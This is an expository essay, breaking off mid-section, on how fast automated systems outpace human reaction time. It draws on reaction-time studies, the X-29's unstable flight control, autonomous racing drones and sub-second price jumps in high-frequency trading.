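# When machines act faster than people can react: decision speed and the limits of human intervention

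## Machine decision cycles, human reaction time and the uncontrollable zone

Many automated systems sense, decide and act within thousandths or millionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to respond to a simple signal, and seconds or minutes to make sense of an unfamiliar situation. When such a system does something unsafe, somebody has to notice, work out what is happening and stop it before the harm becomes permanent. In some cases, nobody can do this in time. The problem occurs in aircraft, share trading, air defence, cars and software agents, and research on it draws on experimental psychology, control engineering and military theory.

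Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a car, which may already have hit a wall by the time the driver sees the danger and brakes.

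Wiener thought that controlling a machine required people both to act quickly and to learn early enough that they need to act. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who falls over despite having strong legs because his brain no longer receives information about the position of his muscles. Similarly, the sorcerer's apprentice might drown while he searches his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, and the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have halted production. The factory isn't fast in the ordinary sense, but its owner still learns of the problem too late. Wiener was concerned with action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is over, and irrevocability matters here as much as speed. He concluded that where people cannot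 interfere, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

### The loop as a model and as a clock

Military writers usually discuss speed in terms of the OODA loop, a model by the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd that divides a decision into four repeated steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, match these steps to human faculties. Observing is perception. Orienting is understanding what has been perceived and predicting what will follow. Deciding is choosing a course of action based on goals and available information, and acting is motor output such as pointing, clicking or steering.

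A machine's sensors, classifier, control rule and motors roughly correspond to the stages of a human reaction. Its decision cycle is the time it takes to go once from sensing to acting. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, including any wait before the machine senses the event. A system with a short decision cycle can still respond a minute late if it checks its sensors only once a minute.

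The OODA loop is poorly suited to measuring decision time, though. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article about AI in military command, treats it as an analogy for how commanders think, and notes that critics find it too abstract and too preoccupied with speed. Boyd put the most emphasis on orientation. He held that it depends on genetic heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding circumstances, and that it shapes what a person observes. The steps therefore feed into one another, and the model does not specify where one ends and the next begins, or how long any of them should take.

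The usual terms for human oversight come from the same vocabulary. DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop* that "the loop" has come to mean a decision-making process in general. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it, while a human on the loop watches the machine act and can interrupt it.

With a person in the loop, the machine waits, so human slowness mostly reduces performance rather than safety, at least where waiting is harmless. Waiting is not harmless if the danger comes from outside, as with an incoming attack. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion article, argues that however fast the other steps become, a person who has to make the decision holds the whole cycle to a human pace. This creates pressure to remove the person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, gives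 the example of isolating a computer that is leaking data, and argues that an organisation that required approval for every such action would in practice end up dropping the requirement. With a person on the loop, the machine does not wait, so human reaction time matters because the person has to act before the harm occurs.

### How quickly people respond

The most basic laboratory measure is simple reaction time, which is how quickly a person can make a single response to a single signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand. Participants pressed a mouse button when a bull's eye appeared on a screen, between 1 and 1.8 seconds after the previous one. The mean time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and the mouse. The researchers estimated that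 detecting the bull's eye took 131 milliseconds and that pressing the button took most of the rest. Other large studies in their survey report means between 233 and 397 milliseconds, and the largest, with more than 107,000 people, found a mean of 261. Slow computer equipment probably inflates some of these figures.

The usual round number of 250 milliseconds fits this evidence, but it describes a person under nearly ideal conditions. The participants in New Zealand had nothing else to do during the four-minute test. They had practised, and they knew what the signal would look like and that it would come within two seconds. They had only one possible response, and their finger already rested on a gaming mouse whose button needed two millimetres of travel. Even so, they missed about 3 per cent of the targets. An operator six hours into a quiet shift has none of these advantages, and even modest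 changes to the task affect reaction times. In *The Tölz Temporal Topography Study*, which presented lights at different places across the visual field, people in their thirties averaged 345 milliseconds and people in their eighties 415. Each degree away from the centre of vision added about 1.7 milliseconds.

Most emergencies also offer more than one possible response. In a choice reaction experiment each of several signals has its own key, and the participant must press the right one. The psychologist W. E. Hick reported in 1952 that the mean time, T, rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, N. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives both Hick's original formula and the version in more recent use:

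T = a log(N + 1)

T = T₀ + a log N

The constant a is estimated from the data. T₀ is the time that does not depend on the number of alternatives, namely sensory delay, a minimum decision time and the movement itself. In the second version, every doubling of N adds the same amount of time because of the logarithm, so going from two buttons to four adds as much as going from four to eight.

Hick's law weakens with practice. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of choices did not affect well-trained people's reaction times. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van ‘t Wout (2017) pointed out that, in the standard experiment, each signal also comes up more often and more recently when there are fewer of them. Holding frequency and recency constant for some signals removed about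 two-thirds of the effect for those signals. These findings offer little reassurance about people supervising a reliable machine, because its faults are neither frequent nor recent. Unless the operator has drilled for a fault, the response will be closer to a beginner's than to a trained subject's.

Another group of experiments measures how fast people can cancel an action they have already begun. This is roughly what someone must do when a warning appears as they reach for an "approve" button. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method, the stop-signal task. Participants press left or right according to an arrow. On a quarter of the trials, a stop signal, such as a cross in place of the arrow, follows after a short delay, and they must hold back the press.

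A successful stop produces no response to time, so researchers estimate how long stopping takes by modelling it as a race between two processes. The "go" process starts with the arrow and the "stop" process starts with the stop signal. The finger presses only if the "go" process finishes first. The computer lengthens the delay between the arrow and the stop signal after each success and shortens it after each failure, until the person fails about half the time. At that point the stop process must be finishing at about the median of the ordinary "go" times. *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* gives an example in which the median "go" time is 300 milliseconds and the average delay before the stop signal is 100, so stopping takes 300 − 100 = 200 milliseconds.

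Muscle recordings suggest that the command to stop arrives somewhat sooner than this method implies. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* reports that muscle activity stopped about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal, some 60 milliseconds earlier than the behavioural estimate. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* also found that muscle activity stopped before the behavioural estimate. The first paper attributes the gap to a "ballistic stage", a final phase in which the brain can no longer stop the press. These figures are also favourable, because experimenters deliberately make the stop signal conspicuous and participants have to stop only their own hand.

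### Recognising and thinking

People take longer to see that a situation is bad than to see that a light has come on. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a study of share prices, puts the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate at about 650 milliseconds. The number probably comes from an experiment published by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma in 1984, which tested a simpler task. According to *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009), players saw a board with only a white king and one black piece, and had to judge whether the king was in check. To recognise checkmate, a player must also see that the king has no escape. The eight participants included one grandmaster, who answered in about a third of the time the beginners needed. If this experiment is the source, 650 milliseconds is the time one exceptional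 expert needed to answer a yes-or-no question about two pieces. Recognising checkmate on a full board would take longer, and so presumably would recognising a problem in a control room.

People also have to understand a situation in a certain order. *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarises the standard account of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means as a whole, and projecting how it will develop. An operator who has not finished perceiving a situation cannot properly comprehend it, let alone predict what will happen next.

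Experience shortens the process. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, applies psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model to AI in military command. In this model, experienced leaders match a situation to a familiar pattern and act on the response that goes with it, without comparing options. This shortcut depends on a familiar pattern, which may be missing when a machine fails in a new way.

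Without one, people have to deliberate, and chess again offers the best timing data. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional games. Time limits ranged from three to ten minutes per player in blitz to at least two hours in classical chess. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which players often know by heart. Moves that took longer tended to be worse. In classical games, each additional minute of thought was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of finding the move that a chess engine rated best.

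Slower decisions were probably worse because players spend longest on the positions they find hardest, which is the explanation Sunde and colleagues favour. The result does not show that thinking does harm, and players with more time left on the clock chose slightly better. It is still a problem for anyone who has to intervene in a machine, because the problems that take the most time are also the ones people are most likely to get wrong.

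*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* found that experts still deliberate when they have less than a minute. When they have too little time to deliberate, they rely on intuition. With even less time, people can only react by reflex, as when a driver swerves to avoid a deer, and psychologists do not ordinarily count that as a decision.

### The intervention window

A person who wants to stop a machine needs all of these abilities, one after another, and then has to wait for the machine to respond. Total response time, R, is the sum of the parts:

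R = detection + understanding + decision + movement + time for the stop to work

Timing starts when the unsafe action starts, so detection includes any delay before a sensor picks up the problem and a display shows it. Suppose an alarm sounds after one second, the operator needs three seconds to understand it, one to decide and half a second to reach the switch, and the machinery takes two more to stop. R is then 7.5 seconds. A clearer alarm could save two seconds, while unusually fast reflexes might save only a twentieth of a second. The same calculation applies when a driver takes the wheel back from an automated car, because the driver can grip the wheel well before working out where the other cars are.

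Organisations and habits add to the total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a warning helps only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it, and reaching that person may take a telephone call or two. People may then hesitate to act. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people tend to avoid emergency stop buttons and let the process run, because a restart is slow and expensive. The paper proposes a button that only pauses the system for a preset time. This would not change the machine's speed, but it could shorten R because people would have less to lose by pressing the button.

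On the other side of the comparison stands the intervention window, H: the time between the start of an unsafe action and the moment after which nobody can prevent its harm. A person can prevent the harm only if

R < H

and the uncontrollable zone is the range of situations in which H is the shorter of the two.

*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety software for AI agents that operate mobile phones, defines the window for intervention more formally. The window opens at the earliest step where the evidence so far justifies stopping the agent, and closes at the "commit" step, where the action crosses a safety boundary. For instance, if the agent has already chosen a recipient, tapping "Share" sends the material without further confirmation, so that tap is the commit step. One task can contain several unsafe events, each with its own window.

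The paper counts in steps rather than seconds, starting from the first evidence of trouble rather than from the unsafe action. This recalls Wiener's point about information. If evidence appears before the harmful tap, such as a wrong recipient on the screen, a supervisor has some time to intervene. But if the harm itself is the first sign of trouble, the supervisor has no time to prevent it, however slowly the agent works.

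### Counting actions, and why the count can mislead

The number of cycles a machine completes while a person responds is the person's reaction time divided by the machine's cycle time. In 250 milliseconds, a system with a one-millisecond cycle can act 250 times, and one with a 10-microsecond cycle can act 25,000 times.

| Human interval | 50 ms cycle | 1 ms cycle | 10 microsecond cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
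| Simple reaction, 250 ms | 5 | 250 | 25,000 |
| Spotting a check in chess, 650 ms | 13 | 650 | 65,000 |
| Ten seconds of deliberation | 200 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Johnson's *To Slow or Not?* describes trading algorithms that work in microseconds, whereas a human needs roughly one second to respond and intervene.

"Uncontrollable zone" is not a settled technical term, but Wu (2025) attempts to put a number on a similar idea in *Strategic Discontinuity in AI-Enabled Warfare*, an essay from the research organisation EPINOVA. Wu defines machine-speed OODA loops as those that run below the threshold of "meaningful human cognitive intervention". In current military systems, Wu writes, the whole sequence from combining sensor data to deciding on an engagement typically takes 1 to 50 milliseconds, while human loops take seconds to minutes.

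Wu's explicit range is better than a vague reference to "machine speed", and nobody in the experiments above could have taken part in a 50-millisecond cycle. But Wu calls the range typical without citing measurements, and leaves cycles between 50 milliseconds and several seconds unclassified. A larger problem is that cycle time describes only the machine, while a person's ability to prevent harm also depends on what the machine controls.

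A controller might adjust the heater in a large tank of water every millisecond. If a fault leaves the heater fully on, the water takes twenty minutes to become dangerous. The controller runs through 1.2 million faulty cycles in that time, but an operator who takes two minutes to notice the temperature and cut the power has eighteen minutes to spare. This is a machine-speed system by Wu's range, but it is well outside the uncontrollable zone.

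AI models, however, often decide slowly. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a model supervising a simulated chemical plant made decisions at least fifteen minutes apart, and each accepted action took effect three minutes later, so a supervisor would have had ample time to review each decision. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), a set of timed tests for simulated robots, shows that a slow decision can still leave very little time to intervene. In one run of a code-entry task, the researchers counted a single decision as taking 4.1 seconds. The decision produced a short program that moved the robot through a series of positions and finished the task 1.4 seconds later, before the model made another decision. Anyone who noticed a mistake only when the robot moved would have had less than a second and a half to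 stop it. Similarly, an AI agent working on a company's files may spend several seconds on each step and delete a database in one of them.

Many fast systems do their damage in small pieces, so whether a person can intervene in time depends on which harm they hope to prevent. If a faulty program makes one bad transaction every millisecond, the window for stopping each one is tiny, and nobody will catch the first. With an R of ten seconds, about 10,000 go through. If each loses $1, the owner loses $10,000, which may be bearable; if each loses $1,000, the owner loses $10 million. In either case, the person can prevent an intolerable loss only if it would come after the tenth second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that late action may prevent additional harm without reversing what has already spread.

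People can have much longer to intervene when an action is reversible. In the example from *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a security program isolates a computer in a few milliseconds, but the computer can go back on the network an hour later if the program was wrong. The paper's test for letting a machine act alone at this speed is whether the organisation can undo the action within a tolerable time. If it can, H is minutes or hours, even though the action was over before anyone could have seen it.

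## Aircraft a human pilot is too slow to fly: the X-29 and racing drones

In an unstable aircraft, a small error in the direction of the nose grows until something corrects it, and can double several times in a second. The X-29, an experimental jet that Grumman built and NASA flew between 1984 and 1992, is a well-documented example. NASA has described it as so unstable that no pilot could fly it without a computer's help. Its wings swept forward instead of back, with small control wings called canards ahead of them. The two X-29s made 422 research flights, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021).

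The X-29's designers made it unstable on purpose. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, which supplied the flight computers, explained why in a 1989 lecture, later printed as *Respect the Unstable* (2003). In a stable aircraft, lift acts behind the centre of gravity, so if the nose rises, the extra lift pushes it down again. The tail has to push down to balance that lift, which wastes lift and adds weight. If lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, the aircraft doesn't need the tail's downward push, but any rise of the nose adds lift that raises it further. The designers wanted the X-29 to be only slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but lift acts much further forward at subsonic speeds, which made the aircraft violently unstable there.

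Gera (1986), in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, compared the X-29 to a reversed weather vane. Engineers express this kind of instability as a negative static margin, which is roughly how far ahead of the centre of gravity the lift acts, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. Two earlier unstable test aircraft had negative margins of 5 and 8 per cent, and the X-29's was nearly 40 per cent.

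A deviation that grows in proportion to its own size is multiplied by e^(pt) after t seconds, where p is the growth rate, and doubles every 0.69/p seconds. Stein put p at up to 6 per second for the X-29, which gives a doubling time of about 0.12 seconds. At that rate, an error of one degree reaches 4.5 degrees in a quarter of a second and 20 degrees in half a second. NASA's figures imply slightly slower growth, with p between 4.6 and 5. Gera reported a doubling time of 0.14 seconds, and Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, reported about 0.15 seconds in the worst case.

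### How delay limits control

Suppose that a pilot or a computer pushes the nose back in proportion to the deviation, x, with a strength k. If the correction were immediate, any k greater than p would work, because the push back would outweigh the growth. With a delay d, the correction depends on what the deviation was d seconds ago:

dx/dt = p x(t) − k x(t − d)

The correction strength k must still exceed p. While a deviation is growing, its old value is smaller than its present one, so a correction weaker than p never stops the growth.

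The delay also sets an upper limit on k. If d is short, the old deviation is roughly the present one minus the change since then, or x(t) − d (dx/dt). Substituting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

(1 − kd) dx/dt = −(k − p) x

Since k is greater than p, the deviation shrinks only if 1 − kd is positive, which means that k must be less than 1/d. A stronger correction overshoots, because it is still responding to an error that has already gone. A workable k therefore has to lie between p and 1/d, and there is room between them only if

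p × d < 1

This derivation uses an approximation, but the exact calculation leads to the same condition. At the upper end of the workable range of k, the deviation swings back and forth at a constant size with some frequency ω. Substituting this swing into the first equation gives p = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd), and dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωd)/(ωd) = 1/(pd). Between 0 and 90 degrees, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle in radians, so 1/(pd) must be greater than 1. The exact upper limit on k is somewhat higher than 1/d, but no k works once p × d reaches 1.

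For an aircraft with p = 6 per second, the approximate limits are:

| Delay | p × d | k must exceed | k must stay below | Growth of an error during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.06 | 6 | 100 | 1.06 times |
| 50 ms | 0.3 | 6 | 20 | 1.35 times |
| 250 ms | 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 times |

The longest tolerable delay is 1/p, where p is the growth rate. That is 167 milliseconds at Stein's growth rate and about 216 at the slowest of NASA's. A controller with a delay of 10 milliseconds is well within these limits, but a person with a delay of 250 milliseconds exceeds them, and any correction strong enough to stop the growth is also strong enough to make the aircraft swing out of control.

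A controller can in theory get past this limit by using a model of the aircraft and a record of its own recent commands to predict the current deviation, then responding to that instead of the old measurement. But any error in the old measurement also grows by a factor of e^(pd) during the delay, and so does the effect of a gust that arrives in the meantime. The controller's sensitivity to error therefore grows at least as fast as e^(pd). At a delay of 250 milliseconds the factor is 4.5, which a good predictor might handle. At one second it is about 400, and a measurement error of a tenth of a degree would become one of 40 degrees.

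Stein reached a similar result without using a delay. He started from Bode's integral, a theorem which implies that a controller can suppress disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others. A more unstable system requires more amplification, and the minimum rises exponentially with the ratio of p to the highest frequency at which the controller works reliably. Stein took that frequency to be about 2 hertz for a person, which gives a minimum amplification of about 4.5 for someone flying an aircraft with p = 6.

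### Balancing sticks

Balancing a stick on a fingertip is a version of the same problem. If all the stick's mass is at the top, its growth rate is p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length. For a one-metre stick, p is about 3 per second, and a shorter stick falls faster. Stein could balance a long stick in front of a lecture audience but found a very short one impossible, and he calculated that the difficulty rises steeply below about a foot and a half. He said that flying the X-29 by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not be expected to keep up for long.

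People who balance sticks respond to how fast the stick is falling as well as to its angle, and this helps. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest stick that such a controller can balance, if the mass is spread evenly along it, as

L = ¾ g d²

With a delay of 250 milliseconds this is 46 centimetres, and doubling the delay quadruples the length. In terms of growth rate, the formula raises the limit on p × d from 1 to about 1.41.

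To test the relationship, Kovacs and colleagues had 27 people balance simulated sticks on a screen by moving a computer mouse. Every stick looked 23 centimetres long, whatever length the computer was simulating, so they could not judge the difficulty by eye. The equipment already delayed their movements by about 122 milliseconds, and the researchers added more delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that delay limited them, because the researchers changed the delay directly while the people and the task stayed the same.

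At 250 milliseconds, Stein's growth rate gives a p × d of 1.5, which is above the higher limit of 1.41, but NASA's doubling times give values between 1.15 and 1.24, which are below it. Only a perfect controller could reach that limit, though. Kovacs and colleagues calculated that if the strength of the response to the stick's angle may be wrong by 10 per cent, the shortest stick that can be balanced becomes more than twice as long. That lowers the limit on p × d to about 0.92, and the X-29 exceeds it on all of these figures. A human pilot was therefore too slow by a modest factor, whereas trading algorithms are faster than people by a factor of a thousand or more.

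### What the X-29's computers did

The X-29's flight control system read its sensors and moved the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. Even so, Stein recalled, the design teams discovered late that the aircraft was "almost too unstable to control" with the hardware they had. Phase margin measures how much additional lag a control system can tolerate. Military rules required a margin of 45 degrees, but Stein's analysis put the X-29's maximum at 35, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the rule.

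Stein blamed the bending of the airframe and the computers' sampling rate. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a later NASA analysis, found that the main bottleneck was the lag of about 50 milliseconds in the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. Much faster processors would therefore have helped little. Grauer's models give a phase margin of 35 degrees at 14.3 radians per second for flight at nine-tenths of the speed of sound at 8,000 feet, which means that about 43 milliseconds of added delay would have made the aircraft unstable.

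No pilot could take over from the computers, so the engineers relied on redundancy. If a controller like this fails, Stein said, "you eject or you die". The aircraft had three digital computers, each with a simpler analog backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if two failed, the system switched to the analog ones. NASA estimated that total system failure was about as likely as mechanical failure in a conventional aircraft.

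The pilots still steered with the stick, and the computers carried out each manoeuvre while keeping the nose steady. Delay mattered much less in steering than in keeping the nose steady. Gera's team fitted a simplified model to the flight data and estimated a lag of more than 200 milliseconds between stick and response, yet no pilot mentioned noticing a delay, even in close formation. Pilots did find the early aircraft sluggish, because its designers had deliberately limited how sharply it could pitch.

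A fast computer cannot always save an unstable aircraft, because control surfaces can only move so far and so fast. Once a deviation is too large for them to counter, it grows whatever the computer commands. The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29, but a prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and the pilot survived. According to the press reports Stein cites, the hardware worked, but the control program became unstable when the surfaces reached their maximum speed.

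### Racing drones

Drone racing allows a direct comparison of human and machine latency. Human pilots wear headsets showing video from a camera on the drone and steer it through a series of gates. They too have help from a fast controller. The pilot sets the total thrust and the drone's rotation speed, and onboard electronics adjust the four motors.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, the first autonomous drone system to beat human champions in races. Swift estimated its position from a camera, a motion sensor and a map of the gates. A small neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, then chose the same kinds of commands a human pilot gives. Swift took 40 milliseconds to go from sensing to action, while expert pilots took an average of 220. At 22 metres per second, a drone travels 0.9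 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220.

The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, on a 75-metre course with seven gates. Three human champions had a week to practise, and flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. Its best time for three laps was 17.47 seconds, about half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

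Latency accounts for some of Swift's lead, but the results do not show how much. Its clearest contribution was at the start, where Swift took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average, equivalent to about a quarter of the half-second gap between the best times. During the race, a shorter delay presumably helped Swift fly close to the drone's physical limits. But Swift also found a shorter line around the course. In one diving turn, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that Swift planned further ahead. Swift also had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel the drone's acceleration. The pilots' one technical advantage was a camera that refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

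Two later contests suggest that low latency is not enough to win. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) raced a drone against the world champion Minchan Kim. The drone's vision system took at most 30 milliseconds per image, and a predictor compensated for the delays in computing and carrying out commands. On a track where the researchers had precise position data for tuning the system, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap using only its own sensors, against Kim's 4.71. But Kim's average includes one lap of almost 16 seconds, and without it the two would be level. His best lap was more than half a second faster than the drone's.

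On a second track without such data, Kim was also faster on average, at 5.80 seconds to the drone's 6.02. The drone was much more consistent, but it could not adapt to an opponent. It crashed four times, including three collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them. The drone lost even though it presumably still reacted faster than he did.

The machine's win in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was more decisive. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human champions in successive knockout rounds. Its neural network commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second, without the usual controller in between. It finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither drone recorded a time in the final. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. The organisers timed each race from the first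 gate, so a faster reaction to the starting signal could not have produced this gap of about two seconds.

Low latency helped, but much of the Delft team's work went into keeping the drone's position estimate accurate. Hard turns overloaded the motion sensor and caused several crashes until the team added a model of the drone's movement to fill in for the sensor. Two other autonomous entries lost to human pilots without recording a time.

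One of the Delft drone's flights also suggests how long a supervisor would have to prevent a crash. Interference ruined the camera images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable one, passing through one gate before hitting the next. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, 25 metres takes about 0.9 seconds. Even if an alarm had sounded the moment the images failed, a supervisor who reacted as fast as an expert pilot would have taken 220 milliseconds to begin responding. They would then have had to understand the problem and steer the drone without usable images.

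## Sub-second price jumps in share markets

Trading firms compete on much shorter timescales than drone pilots do. On an electronic exchange, firms post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and the exchange's computer handles incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the price of a share index future jumps in Chicago, related shares in London are briefly too cheap. Fast firms race to buy those shares at the old price while the firms selling them race to cancel their offers, and the firm whose message arrives first usually wins.

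*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured latency arbitrage, the practice of profiting by reacting faster than other traders, on the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first. Ordinary market records omit failed attempts, so the researchers obtained all 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies, with times accurate to a microsecond.

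Shares in the hundred largest companies each averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46. These gaps are differences between firms' reaction times, so two firms that respond in 40 and 47 microseconds finish 7 microseconds apart. The fastest reaction in the data was 29 microseconds, more than 8,000 times faster than a person, who takes a quarter of a second to react. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares and lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day.

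Firms now compete over nanoseconds (billionths of a second). At Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, some start sending an order before they know whether they want it. According to Eurex's *Insights into trading system dynamics*, the first bytes reserve a place in the network queue, and the quantity and price can follow up to 100 nanoseconds later. According to Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the French firm Mosaic Finance complained that rivals had used an illegitimate version of this technique to gain about 3.2 nanoseconds. Light travels about a metre in that time. Eurex called the claims baseless. It later announced a change to its traffic limits from April 2026, and traders quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* said this would end the practice.

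### Eighteen thousand jumps

Losing one of these races costs little. Share prices also make much larger moves in less than a second, and researchers disagree about whether fast machines cause them.

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast jumps. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, whose journal version appeared in 2013, they defined a crash as at least ten price falls without a rise in between, adding up to more than 0.8 per cent in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike is the same pattern with rises instead of falls. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day. Jumps remained common afterwards. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, a 2017 paper, put the rate in the US stock market at about a dozen a day.

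Some of the jumps were very large. On 4 November 2009, shares with the symbol ABK fell 14 per cent in 20 consecutive drops over 25 milliseconds. The total fall was only 22 cents, because each share cost less than two dollars. On 1 October 2010, shares with the symbol SMCI rose by $2.75, or 26 per cent, also in 25 milliseconds.

Johnson's team then asked whether short jumps differed in kind from longer ones. Over longer periods, price changes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of changes above a given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles. For example, if a quarter as many jumps exceed 2 per cent as exceed 1 per cent, then a quarter as many exceed 4 per cent as exceed 2 per cent. The researchers fitted a power law to the sizes of all jumps that lasted longer than a threshold, then lowered the threshold. The fit was very good for jumps of more than a second,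 but it broke down when the threshold reached about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

The researchers inferred that people drop out of the market at these durations, leaving only machines to move the price. Most investors own the shares they watch, so a fall alarms them and they act as fast as they can, but they have no need to hurry when the price rises. That would explain why the change came at a shorter duration for crashes. They also noted that 650 milliseconds matches their figure for a chess grandmaster recognising checkmate, but that figure probably comes from a simpler task.

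The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Brave new world*, a longer review for the British government, Johnson and Zhao counted about 2,000 jumps lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds but only about a tenth as many lasting 900 to 1,000. A small sample seldom fails this kind of test, so the good fit above one second may partly reflect how few long jumps there were. They did find other differences, including a sharp increase in average jump size above one second. But the data could not directly show that people had stopped taking part, because they contained prices and times, not the identities of traders.

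### A model of crowded strategies

Johnson's team explained the change with a model in which N traders, human or machine, repeatedly decide whether to buy or sell. They all see the same history, which shows whether the price rose or fell at each of the last m steps. A strategy is a table that gives an action for every possible history, with entries such as "sell after two falls". Each trader holds a few randomly chosen strategies and follows whichever has done best lately, or stays out if none has done well enough. A strategy scores a point when it would have put its user in the minority, because someone who buys while most others sell gets a better price.

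With a memory of two steps there are four possible histories and 16 possible tables. Many of these are nearly the same, and the number of clearly different strategies is 2^(m+1), or eight. The model's behaviour depends on the ratio of strategies to traders:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is well above 1, few traders share a strategy and their orders largely cancel out, so the typical price change grows roughly with the square root of N. When η is below 1, many traders unknowingly use the same strategy and act together, so the typical change grows in proportion to N.

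Suppose there are 101 traders. If they remember nine steps, there are 1,024 strategies, η (the ratio of strategies to traders) is about 10, and the model's formula gives a typical price change of 9.5 units. If they remember only two steps, there are about 13 traders for every strategy, η is 0.08, and the typical change is between 20 and 29 units.

Crowding can also produce a long run of falls. If the price has just fallen three times and the most popular strategies are to sell after three falls, the price falls again. The last three moves are still falls, so the same traders sell again. The run ends when repeated losses have lowered the selling strategies' scores.

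The researchers linked crowding to speed by assuming that very fast algorithms have to be simple and can use little information about the past. This makes m small and pushes η below 1, so the model produces many abrupt jumps at short durations. Over longer periods, η stays high because people use a wide variety of strategies and can override their programs. Based on the model, adding traders whose strategies oppose the most popular ones should make the jumps about ten times smaller without requiring people to react.

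The model shows that crowding could produce such jumps, though Johnson and Zhao acknowledged that the model's resemblance to the data does not prove it correct. The model also has no reaction times, because all its traders act at once at each tick of a clock. Its jumps come from too many traders following too few strategies, so slow human traders who all followed the same few rules would produce them too. Speed matters to this explanation only if it makes strategies less varied, and the researchers did not measure whether it does.

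### Large orders and thin order books

The duration of a price move is also weak evidence of who started it. A person might spend an hour deciding to sell, and the exchange might then fill the whole order in a few milliseconds. A large sell order uses up the best offer to buy in the exchange's order book (its list of waiting offers), then the next best, and so on. If there are few offers to buy, the price falls a long way.

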